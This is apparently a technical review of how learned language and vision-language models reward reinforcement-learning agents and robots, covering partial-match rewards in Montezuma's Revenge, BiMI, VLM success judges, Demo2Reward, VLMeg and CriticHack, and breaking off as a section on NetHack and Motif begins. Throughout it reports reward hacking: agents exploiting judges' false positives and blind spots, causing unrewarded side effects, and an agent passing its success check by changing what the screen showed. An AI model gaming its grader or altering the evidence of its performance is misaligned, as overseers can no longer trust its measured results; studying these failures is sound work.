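A reward based on a finite set of questions encourages an agent to cover what is in the questions and is unaffected by anything else it does. An agent could therefore interact with everything in the room, much as a captioning model could write an overlong caption. EAGER does not penalise wrong answers, so an agent that picked up every ball in turn could still receive the bonus when it reached the red one. BabyAI's task reward discourages this because it shrinks with every step. Without a task reward, a designer could limit the number of steps, but the video captions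 suggest that a limit reduces waste without making the remaining behaviour correct.

Side effects are the agent's equivalent of the straw hats. An agent that puts the red ball next to the blue box may have moved every other object in the room on the way, and none of the four questions asks about that. The agent can also exploit this gap more easily than the captioner can. CapRL hides its questions from the captioner, so any detail might matter. EAGER's agent reads the instruction, and the masking rule always makes the same questions from it, so training can fit the agent's behaviour to those questions.

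A correctness term for an agent would check whether the instruction called for each change the agent made. This is harder than checking a caption. A picture shows whether the children are wearing hats, but "open the green door" does not mention the key that the agent has to fetch first, so a strict check would penalise a necessary step. If the check carried too much weight, the agent could also raise its score by doing less, as the captioner did by writing shorter captions.

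## Montezuma's Revenge: paying for partly followed instructions

EAGER rewards an agent separately for each part of an instruction, so the agent can earn reward without finishing the task. Two studies from the University of Melbourne measured the harm such partial rewards can do. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, trained agents on single rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, extended the work to two other games and proposed a fix.

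Both studies use a model to give one score for how well the agent's behaviour matches a whole sentence of instructions, rather than generating questions.

### Three ways to reward the same instructions

Even a short instruction contains several requirements. For "climb down the ladder", Huang and colleagues distinguish the action (climbing down), the place or object (the ladder) and the step's position in the sequence. They call behaviour that meets only some of these a partial match. For instance, an agent that jumps off the ledge beside the ladder may reach the right place by the wrong action.

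They expect any learned matching model to reward partial matches. Such models give smooth scores, so a partial match scores almost as high as a full one. A cut-off cannot cleanly separate the two, because a slightly low score may mean either a partial match or a full match that the model has scored too low.

The 2023 experiments used three rooms of the game, with instructions from players' forums. In room A2, the agent has to go down a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump to a rope and then to a platform, go down another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb to a key. Then it must return to the start and leave through the door on the left. The agents learned with PPO and a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Each method had ten runs of 20 million frames in each room.

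A learned matching model has many faults, so the researchers first isolated the effect of partial matches. They wrote programs that compared the agent's actions and states with known correct ones, using three rules:

- **Full match**: the agent earns 1 for carrying out an instruction completely and in the right order.
- **Partial match**: the agent also earns a smaller reward, 0.5, for a partial match. The order still matters.
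- **Any order**: full and partial matches earn reward even if the agent does the steps in the wrong order.

They also trained a real matching model on 5,000 three-second clips of people playing the game, each with a sentence describing it. About a third of the matches the best version reported on test clips were wrong.

Each score in the table is the fraction of attempts during training that succeeded, so an agent that learns early scores higher. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal at all.

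| Added to PPO and the novelty bonus | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Average | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full match | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial match | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Any order | 0.152 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned model | 0.174 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Rewarding partial matches cut the average score to a third of the baseline, and more than a quarter of the runs never succeeded. The learned model did even worse. In room A2, its agents moved much like those trained under the partial-match rule, which suggests that the simulated rule reproduced a real fault.

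The full-match rule had the best average, but only because of room A1. It slowed learning in room A2, where the agent with only the novelty bonus found a shortcut by jumping from the cliff straight to the rope, while the other agents followed the instructions down the ladder. Even a perfect reward for following instructions can therefore slow an agent's learning if the instructions don't describe the best route.

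Huang and colleagues call A1 the simplest of the three rooms and acknowledge that language rewards sped up learning there. The forum advice for this room is mostly to wait for laser gates to switch off. A bonus for reaching new places gives an agent little reason to stand still, which may explain why the baseline did so poorly.

They also argue that earlier language rewards seemed successful because they were compared with weak agents. PPO without the novelty bonus failed in every run. In room A2, adding the full-match reward to plain PPO raised its success rate to 100 per cent, but its score was 0.287, less than half of what PPO with the novelty bonus achieved without any instructions.

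### The door and the key

Under the any-order rule, no run succeeded in room A2. The agent kept following the last instruction, which was to walk to the door on the left, although it had no key.

The door is close to the starting point, so an agent early in training soon reaches it by chance. Walking to it matches part of the last instruction and earns a reward. Training then makes the agent go left more often, and so less often down the ladder towards the key. An attempt that heads for the key but fails early may well earn less than one that goes straight to the locked door.

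As a safeguard, the researchers set the rewards so that a partly matching attempt always earned less in total than a fully matching one. The best policy was still to fetch the key and leave, and in theory training should eventually have found it. But an agent learns only from attempts it has made, so the larger reward cannot influence it until it has brought the key back to the door at least once. The novelty bonus did not help either, probably because such a bonus fades as places become familiar, while the reward for approaching the door does not.

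EAGER's limit on the size of its bonuses is the same kind of safeguard, and it can't ensure that the agent ever succeeds either.

Rewarding answers to one question at a time can cause the same problem, because each bonus rewards a partial match. EAGER's masking rule would turn "walk through the left door" into "walk through the ___ door". If the answerer filled in "left" when the agent had only approached the door, the agent could earn that bonus near the start of every attempt. Removing each question once it is answered would not prevent this, because all the questions return in the next attempt.

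Carta and colleagues nevertheless had good results on Sequence, where their questions also ignored order. The task layouts may explain the difference. In BabyAI the agent can usually walk to the objects in either half of the instruction, whereas in room A2 the route to the key leads away from the rewarded door and past several dangers.

In another of the 2023 experiments, agents learned about as fast as before when the instructions skipped intermediate steps, but training took longer and the results varied more when the instructions left out all the actions and named only the places. EAGER's questions have a similar gap because they never hide a verb.

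Huang and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a separate score for each kind of requirement. Questions could provide these scores, but adding them up would bring back the partial reward. To avoid that, the program would have to reward the agent only after it had met every requirement of the step, which makes rewards rarer again.

### Scores from a vision-language model

The 2024 study used CLIP, a model from 2021 that learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The reward is the cosine similarity of the vector v for the agent's behaviour and the vector w for the instruction:

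r = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and lower the further apart they point. Sentences with mostly the same words tend to have similar vectors, even if they ask for different results. Huang and colleagues give the example of taking a red pill or a blue one. A question that masks the colour avoids this particular weakness, because the answerer has to choose between "red" and "blue".

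The experiments tested two existing ways of using such scores. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest frame, and ELLM-, a simplified version of ELLM, compares it with changes over several frames. In both, the agent collects reward for one sentence until the total reaches 2, and then the program moves on to the next sentence. An agent can therefore be credited with completing an instruction by collecting small undeserved scores, such as 0.2 at each of ten steps for something irrelevant.

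Before training any agents, the researchers altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that the recorded behaviour no longer followed the instruction. They played recordings backwards and put "do not" in front of instructions. They also joined two tasks, then swapped the order of the recordings or removed one of them. The altered pairs still got high scores, although the researchers had trained the models to reject similar pairs.

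The agents then trained in three environments:

- Montezuma's Revenge, now with 97 instructions covering many rooms
- a MiniGrid task in which the agent must visit at least three objects in a given order
- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, with instructions that lead to mining a diamond

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents received rewards over large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs. In MiniGrid, the models also missed many real successes, probably because MiniGrid's plain shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on.

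The next table shows the agents' scores, which combine the success rates for all the instructions and are higher for agents that succeed consistently. The novelty bonus is DEIR, a newer one. The last column gives the average difference from the agent that gets only this bonus.

| Added to PPO | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter | Compared with novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
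| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

On their own, both similarity rewards did worse than no extra reward, but the evidence is uneven across the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the scores are close together, and adding similarity to the novelty bonus did no harm. None of the agents got far in that game because they trained for 8 million frames, while Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of about a billion to master it.

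Part of the shortfall in Crafter came from the instructions, a fixed list that didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. False rewards therefore can't account for all of it, but the result is still a reason not to rely on test accuracy. On recorded examples from Crafter, 98 per cent of the matches reported by the models were correct, yet the agents scored only about half as much as the agent with the novelty bonus. Those examples came from expert play, much as the test questions for EAGER's answerer came from the bot's attempts.

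### Why false rewards do more harm than missed ones

A matching model gives a false positive when it rewards behaviour that did not do what the instruction said, and a false negative when it fails to reward behaviour that did. A model that missed every success would leave the agent to learn as if it had no instructions. In the 2023 experiments, many false positives were worse than no instruction rewards. The agent without instructions scored 0.550 and succeeded in every run, while the agent trained under the partial-match rule, which never missed a full match, scored only 0.183.

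The 2024 study also compared missed rewards with false ones, using a program with access to the correct subgoals. One version stopped rewarding a certain percentage of the subgoals. Another rewarded them all but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 for reaching each of a set of places covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' scores more, but the comparison is not quite even. A map has far more places than subgoals, so the same percentage produces many more false rewards than missed ones.

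The theoretical argument treats the reward as a forecast. Let h(s) be the future reward that the matching model implies for state s, and V\*(s) the most the agent could really achieve from there. Earlier work on such forecasts had derived a limit on how much they can set the agent back. The limit is proportional to the sum of two terms:

A = E\* [Σ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V\*(sₜ) − h(sₜ))]

B = E [Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ\*(sₜ))]

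Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when training relies more on the forecast, and Ṽ\* is the highest value attainable once the forecast is part of the reward. A is an average over the states the best policy visits, and B is an average over the states the agent visits.

Missed rewards make h too low, which increases A. If the forecast is cautious enough everywhere, B is zero or negative, and A alone sets the limit. False rewards can make B positive. They also attract the agent to the states where h is too high, so B can keep growing as the agent learns. For example, the more often the agent goes to the locked door, the more its experience consists of states that the reward overrates.

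This argument shows only that false rewards can raise an upper limit on the damage, which does not prove that learning will be slower. It replaced an earlier derivation, similar to one in the 2023 paper. Huang and colleagues now mark that earlier derivation as deprecated because a reviewer found it problematic. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the argument.

Later studies of language models help to show when false positives matter most. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training in which a right-or-wrong reward flips at random. In their analysis, the two kinds of mistake count equally, and the outcome depends on

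J = 1 − FN − FP

where FN is the share of right answers that go unrewarded and FP the share of wrong answers that earn a reward. With 30 per cent false negatives and 20 per cent false positives, J is 0.5. As long as J is positive, wrong answers earn a reward less often than right ones, and training gradually eliminates them. Noise only slows this down.

The false rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are tied to particular places rather than random, so an agent can collect them again in the next attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same distinction for programming tasks and calls a persistent false positive "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". In its experiments with small language models, however, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training, and the models still improved. Agents seem to exploit a persistent false reward only when they can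 easily find it, as Huang's agents found the door.

False positives also matter more when a system picks the best of many attempts. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, considered a checker that accepts a share α of wrong answers and every right one. If a share p of all answers is right, the chance of picking a right answer approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

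as the number of attempts grows. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.05, that is about 69 per cent, however many attempts the system makes. If the checker instead misses some right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the chance approaches 100 per cent. Missed answers only mean that the system needs more attempts.

### A stricter reward

Huang and colleagues designed their repair, BiMI, to accept more missed rewards in exchange for fewer false ones. For an instruction l and a trajectory τ, the reward is

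r = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

where p(l | τ) is the matching score and q a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The agent receives this reward once, and the program then moves on to the next instruction, so small scores no longer add up.

The researchers set q from the scores of genuine matches, aiming for at least 90 per cent of them to pass. This limits missed rewards but does not guarantee a limit on false matches.

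The subtracted term p(l) lowers the reward for some of the remaining false matches. It is the share of steps in the agent's previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the model detected "climb the ladder" at 2 per cent of steps, the reward is 0.98. At 70 per cent, the reward is only 0.30, because such frequent detections are probably wrong. The name stands for "binary mutual information", and the formula is a simplified version of the measure used to explain why answers carry information about a goal.

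| Added to PPO | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI improved both reward models in Montezuma's Revenge and MiniGrid, and the agents now got very little reward for falling off cliffs. On its own, it never did as well as the novelty bonus. Using both gave the best results, scoring more than 50 per cent above the novelty bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge but only slightly above it in MiniGrid. The researchers explain that BiMI's rare rewards mark the important points on the route, while the novelty bonus encourages the agent to explore between them.

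In Crafter, BiMI made both reward models worse. The threshold and one-time reward helped slightly on their own, but subtracting p(l) more than cancelled the gain. Agents there must repeat actions such as drinking to survive, and the subtraction lowers the reward for any instruction that is detected often, whether the detections are wrong or the agent really keeps carrying it out. Even with the novelty bonus, BiMI's agents scored below plain PPO, which had no instructions to follow.

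Huang and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose tasks with very rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They add that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help an agent explore, as long as the reward is low enough not to overvalue that behaviour. The 2023 paper also notes that even a flawed language reward may be worth having where exploration is dangerous.

Models newer than CLIP still require caution. *VLAW* (2026) also had to raise the threshold for success because a current vision-language model answered "yes" too readily. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that BiMI has not effectively solved the problem of false positives, although they did not include it in their experiments. Their method for training simulated robot arms also suppresses low scores, and without that step their agents learned more slowly and less reliably.

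Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, use the model sparingly and add a reward for exploration, as BiMI's most successful version did. Their program queries a vision-language model about success at most once per attempt, and only if some moment in the attempt resembled a generated video of the finished task. Until then, a separate reward for following that video guides the agent.

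## Robots graded by asking a model whether the task is done

Since about 2023, researchers have tried a more direct way to reward an agent for following an instruction. They turn the instruction into a question, such as "Did the robot put the lid on the pot?", and a vision-language model answers it using only camera images of the attempt. EAGER also takes its questions from the instruction, but here a single question covers the whole task, so a robot that does half of it should get no reward.

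### Success as a yes-or-no question

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) called their version SuccessVQA, after visual question answering. A template turns each task into a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" People watched recorded attempts and marked the moment of success, if there was one. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds and kept eight frames of each. The right answer was "yes" if the clip ended with the task done. The researchers trained Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to give these answers.

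They did this in three settings: a simulated house in which agents carry out spoken-style requests, a real robot arm that inserts and removes gears, and first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs. For each of the first two, they also had models built for that setting alone. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The ranges cover six gear tasks.

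| Test | Flamingo | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| House: new attempts at familiar tasks | 83.4 | 80.6 |
| House: new agents, familiar tasks | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| House: new agents, new tasks | 59.3 | 49.9 |
| Gears: same camera as in training | 82–96 | 97–99 |
| Gears: different camera | 76–91 | 51–86 |
| Gears: extra objects in view | 82–96 | 72–94 |
| First-person videos: new videos | 62 | – |

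Flamingo did much better than the specialised models when the camera moved. On new tasks in the house, it was only nine percentage points more accurate than guessing, while human raters were about 88 per cent accurate.

An attempt consists of many clips, so Du and colleagues needed a rule for combining the answers. With the gears, an attempt succeeds if the model answers "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. In the house, some tasks are actions rather than states to reach, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, so a "yes" for any clip is enough. This second rule makes it easier to pass by mistake. If a model wrongly accepted 5 per cent of clips at random, an attempt of ten clips would have a 40 per cent chance of passing wrongly.

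Only one of their experiments trained policies. Flamingo selected the successful attempts from existing human demonstrations, and a policy for each gear task learned to imitate them. The policies succeeded in 55 to 75 per cent of 20 trials. In a harder test with the large gear, the policy succeeded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for one trained on the specialised model's selection. Because the demonstrations were collected beforehand, training could not lead a policy to seek out behaviour that Flamingo misjudged. Du and colleagues recommended studying the effects of false positives and false negatives before using such a model as a reward.

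### Training on nothing but the model's verdict

A group at Google DeepMind took that step in the same year. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents with no reward except a model's verdict. Their models belonged to the CLIP family, which cannot answer questions, so they turned its similarity scores into a yes or no. For an image o and a goal l, let

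p = exp(f(o) · g(l) / τ) / Σ exp(f(o) · g(l′) / τ)

where f and g turn the image and the sentence into vectors, τ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores, and the sum covers the agent's goal and a sample of other goals. The agent receives 1 if p exceeds a threshold, and the attempt ends. A picture of a kitchen resembles every sentence about kitchens, so the formula asks whether the picture fits this goal better than it fits the others.

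The agents had to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, or open a named app on a simulated Android phone. True success rose along with the model's reward, with a steady gap between the two. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", by which they meant that true reward did not fall while the model's reward kept rising. An agent that regularly collected some undeserved reward without getting worse would pass that test. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. Describing the goal as a "Screenshot of" the app "on Android" worked better than a command to open it, perhaps because CLIP models learn from captions that describe pictures.

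### A rising reward and no success

Three years later, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result with a much more capable model. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task called Assemble-Nut. After every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL judged from the frames so far whether the robot had done it, and this judgement was the only reward. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the robot never succeeded, even though it could also draw on a policy copied from demonstrations.

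The judge's error rates help to explain this. On clips from three expert demonstrations, it accepted 5.3 per cent of those in which the task was unfinished and only 0.6 per cent of those in which it was complete, so an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn the reward. In the formula of Rad and colleagues, J is 1 − 0.994 − 0.053, or about −0.05, and when J is below zero even purely random errors would train the agent to fail. The judge's errors also followed a pattern, as it tended to report success while the arm was still picking up the nut. Because it gave a new verdict at every step, an agent that found such a moment could prolong it and be rewarded repeatedly. EAGER prevents this by removing questions once they are answered.

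Models built or sold as stronger judges make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed for robots, gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey hanging above the towel it should have been lying on. The same model gave two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes ruin training. Robots started from random movements on 40 tasks, and their only reward was a model's estimate of progress, rather than a yes or no. They reached a 50 per cent success rate on only seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini. In most failures, the model's estimate was high although the robot had not done the task. The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when objects were only close to where they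 belonged.

Schroeder and colleagues trained their own judge on videos that included clumsy and failed attempts, and robots using it reached 50 per cent on 24 tasks. Reward hacking increased substantially when they trained the judge only on expert videos. EAGER's answerer also learned only from successful attempts.

### Rewriting the question

Gumbsch and colleagues left the judge as it was and changed the question. Their method, Demo2Reward, does all its work before the robot starts to learn:

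1. Someone records a few successful demonstrations (three in simulation, ten for the real robot) and marks the frames in which the task is complete.
2. The program makes a clip ending at every frame of every demonstration. Most of these clips show the task unfinished.
3. The judge answers the current question for each clip.
4. A second vision-language model receives the question, its error rates and a few of the misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording.
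5. The program keeps the new wording if it scores better than the old one, then tries again, up to a hundred times.

The score of a wording is

TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it accepts. Recognising every single success is therefore worth no more than avoiding false positives on one unfinished clip in a hundred. The drawback is that a wording to which the judge always answers "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely escapes from it. The researchers run ten searches and keep the best result.

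| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 → 41.3% | 0 → 0 |
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0 |

The zeros in the last column make the method look better than it is, because the program chose the wording using these same clips. The clips also all come from demonstrations that went on to succeed, so none shows a robot that drops the nut beside the peg and stops.

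Training robots with the new question is a better test of it. In these experiments, the model graded each attempt once, at the end. Robots trained with the original question solved only some of the four simulated tasks, and far less often than robots trained on the true reward. Rewriting the question raised success rates by up to 40 per cent. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, robots trained with the rewritten question succeeded almost as often as those trained on the true reward. Success with the true reward peaked at roughly 60 to 80 per cent across the tasks.

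On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, training with the rewritten question gave a success rate 20 per cent higher than training with the original after about a hundred attempts, averaged over three runs. This matched the success rate of a robot trained with a hand-made check. That check was also a proxy, since it tested whether the robot's hand was within a few centimetres of a target position. The rewritten question required the lid to rest on the pot with the gripper no longer holding it.

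The can and the square nut are the most informative cases, because the policies improved even though the new wording made the judge miss more successes. J fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for the can and from 0.32 to 0.07 for the nut. The rates come from clips of demonstrations, not the robots' own attempts, but like the results in Montezuma's Revenge, they suggest that a false reward does more harm than a missed one.

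Some of the new wordings are strange. One describes a blue stick as red, which the researchers attribute to how the judge perceives the scene. With another, the judge accepts the mug only if a small green dot is visible near the machine's spout. For the instruction "grasp the cover and close the box with it", the judge is asked whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is on top, but not whether the box is closed. Robots trained with this wording did about as well as robots trained with others, so the cues evidently correlated with success in that simulation. They might not elsewhere, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a wording may overfit its few demonstrations.

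### Showing the judge what success looks like

Liu and colleagues thought a vision-language model needed something to compare a scene with when judging whether a task was done. Their system, VLMeg, calls the model at most once per attempt and gives it three pictures: the scene at the start, the scene with the task complete, and the moment to be judged. The picture of the completed task comes from a video generator, which they adapted with three to five expert videos. The generator makes a video of a successful attempt from the robot's actual starting position.

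They tested this on 20 images from a task in which the robot turns a tap. In half of them the robot had turned the tap, and in the other half its arm was in almost the same position but had not touched it. The judge was right 42 per cent of the time from the current image alone, which is worse than chance, and every time when it also had the reference pictures. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large. A score of 42 per cent is not possible on a single pass through 20 images, so it is presumably an average over repeated queries.

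The reference pictures did not help when the arm was in an unusual position. On another 20 images, with nothing blocking the view, the judge accepted 20 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, so its verdicts did not indicate whether the tap had turned. A robot that found its own way of turning the tap would score no better than one that failed.

This is why VLMeg chooses which frame to show. A small network turns frames into vectors, and the program sends the judge the frame

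t\* = argmaxₜ maxᵢ cos(E(oₜ), E(vᵢ))

where oₜ is the robot's view at step t, the vᵢ are the last frames of the generated video, and E is the network. In words, it picks the moment that looks most like the finished task. The last frame of an attempt is often a poor choice, because the arm may be in front of the tap or may have moved on to an odd position. On three tasks, the judge was more accurate with the chosen frame than with the last one.

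With this choice, the reward shows that the task looked complete at some moment, but not necessarily at the end. If a robot slides a plate into position and then pushes it out again, the closest frame still shows the plate in position. The rule Du and colleagues used for the gears would catch this because it requires a "yes" for the last clip.

Liu and colleagues trained robots from scratch on 12 simulated tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and VLMeg did better than five other reward models on all of them. In further runs with parts of the system removed, robots learned less well when the judge always got the last frame. Without the judge, some attempts earned high rewards for copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object. These runs did not test the reference pictures separately, so the evidence for those remains the 20 images.

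The three tasks on a real arm were closing a drawer, putting an apple on a plate and stacking cubes. During training, success rose and people had to intervene less, whereas with the reward model from *RoboReward* they had to keep intervening. But these interventions also brought the arm closer to the generated video, which made the reward easier to get. The experiment shows that a judge can replace the person who presses a key to mark each success, but it is weaker evidence that a robot can learn from the judge alone.

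In experiments by Gumbsch and colleagues, by contrast, robots learned worse when the judge also received a demonstration video as a reference. They also learned worse when the judge got only the final frame or the complete video instead of five frames. The researchers suspect that longer inputs made the task harder for their judge, which had 8 billion parameters. In VLMeg, a judge of that size did much worse than GPT-5.5.

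### What the last image leaves out

A camera's view can hide a failure from the judge. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray and showed a judge one final image from a low camera in front. When the gripper still held the cube above the tray's rim, the judge rejected all 160 attempts. When it held the cube a little lower, the rim hid the gap beneath the cube, and the judge accepted 148 of 160.

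Training can make such blind spots matter more, even if the robot never exploits them. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the arm only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful. They recorded the judge's verdicts but did not use them in training.

| | Before learning | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Cube still held above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
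| Still held, and wrongly accepted | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of these failures that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |

The robot made far fewer mistakes, but the judge caught a smaller share of the remaining ones. As the arm learned to release the cube lower down, the cube was also lower in the remaining failures, and more often behind the rim. This may be peculiar to the experiment's simple controller, which used the same height setting for releasing and holding. Still, it shows why a judge that is accurate on a robot's first attempts may become less accurate as the robot learns.

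A single picture also doesn't show the order of events, which EAGER's answerer could at least see in the trajectory. More frames don't help if the question tells the judge to ignore them, and several of Demo2Reward's wordings tell it to ignore everything before the final frame. SuccessVQA can detect an action that leaves no trace, such as hitting the candle, but it judges each clip separately, so it can't check whether one thing happened before another.

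The third gap is that a question about the lid, like EAGER's questions, does not cover damage or other side effects, such as a glass that the robot knocked over on its way to the pot. The closest measurement is in *CriticHack*, whose judge, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from eight frames. When the instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points.

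The researchers also counted every attempt in which the robot pulled the other drawer open by more than 20 millimetres, including successful attempts. This share rose by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 when they trained on the simulator's success signal. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials after training on Robometer's score.

All of this assumes that the images accurately show the scene. An agent that can alter its own observations can also alter the evidence used to grade it, as one did in the game NetHack.

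### Repairs that faced a learning robot

Researchers have tried some repairs on a robot in training, but *VLAW* tested its confidence threshold only on saved recordings. It asks a model whether a video shows the task done, and counts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled trajectories, the model without the threshold accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the trajectories it accepted were failures. The paper reports far fewer false positives with the threshold.

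The judge selected which attempts from a learned simulator the robot would imitate. Average success on five real tasks rose from 46 to 87 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a robot that imitated only its own real successes. The researchers did not train a robot without the threshold, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the threshold.

Guan and colleagues did train with stricter thresholds. In each round the arm made 100 attempts, the judge selected some, and the program adjusted the controller to imitate those. They compared three safeguards: a higher threshold, a second question about whether the gripper was still holding the cube, and a second camera whose image the judge checked after accepting the first. The table gives the final success rates in four of their eight settings. When the simulator selected the attempts instead, the rate was 97.0%.

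| Judge, task and camera | No safeguard | Higher threshold | Second question | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, stacking, angled | 85.6 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Smaller judge, tray, front | 75.6 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 94.0 |
| Smaller judge, stacking, front | 91.4 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 93.8 |
| Larger judge, tray, front | 95.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

The higher threshold helped in six of the eight settings but did badly in one, where it was set at 0.995. The judge then accepted only about a third of the genuine successes in test images, too few for proper learning. Missed rewards may do less harm than false ones, but they can still hinder training. The second camera improved results in seven settings and lowered them by 0.4 points in the other. It was the most reliable safeguard, probably because it gives the judge new evidence, whereas a higher threshold only requires more confidence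 from the same picture. However, the controller had only a few adjustable parameters, and a neural network would have more ways to find a pose that the judge wrongly accepts from both views.

*CriticHack* removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, redraws the frames and has Robometer score them. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. Robots trained this way gained 14.1 points of success, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. On the physical robot, these failures made up 10.8 per cent of trials. The method needs a simulator for training. It also removes the reward for side effects without penalising them, so a robot that opens both drawers gets the same score as one that opens only the right one.

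The same researchers found a way to predict the problem. On the untrained robot's attempts, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, hardly better than chance. Robometer had looked accurate overall because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

Their check is to label the untrained robot's attempts by outcome and compare the judge's average score for each outcome. If opening the wrong drawer scores above the average attempt, training should make it more common. In a stacking task, where the robot in effect chooses between two cubes, they compare the wrong choice with successful stacks instead. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040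 for one training run, but it can only test for wrong outcomes that someone has already thought of.

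## NetHack: a shaping reward that helped an agent cheat the task

While testing a new shaping reward in *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that an agent that had learned to play the video game NetHack got past its success check by changing what the screen showed. The program that tested for success read the screen correctly, unlike the vision-language models that graded robots, which sometimes misread accurate images.

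NetHack, first released in 1987, sends the player down a dungeon of about fifty levels to fetch an amulet and carry it back out. The game generates a new dungeon each time and fills it with monsters. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers usually train agents on the game's score. But the score is itself a proxy for winning, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet.

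### Comparing game messages

Motif does not generate questions from a goal. It always asks a language model the same thing: which of two game messages is more likely to mean progress in NetHack. The game prints a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of screens, such as "You find a hidden door." The method has three stages:

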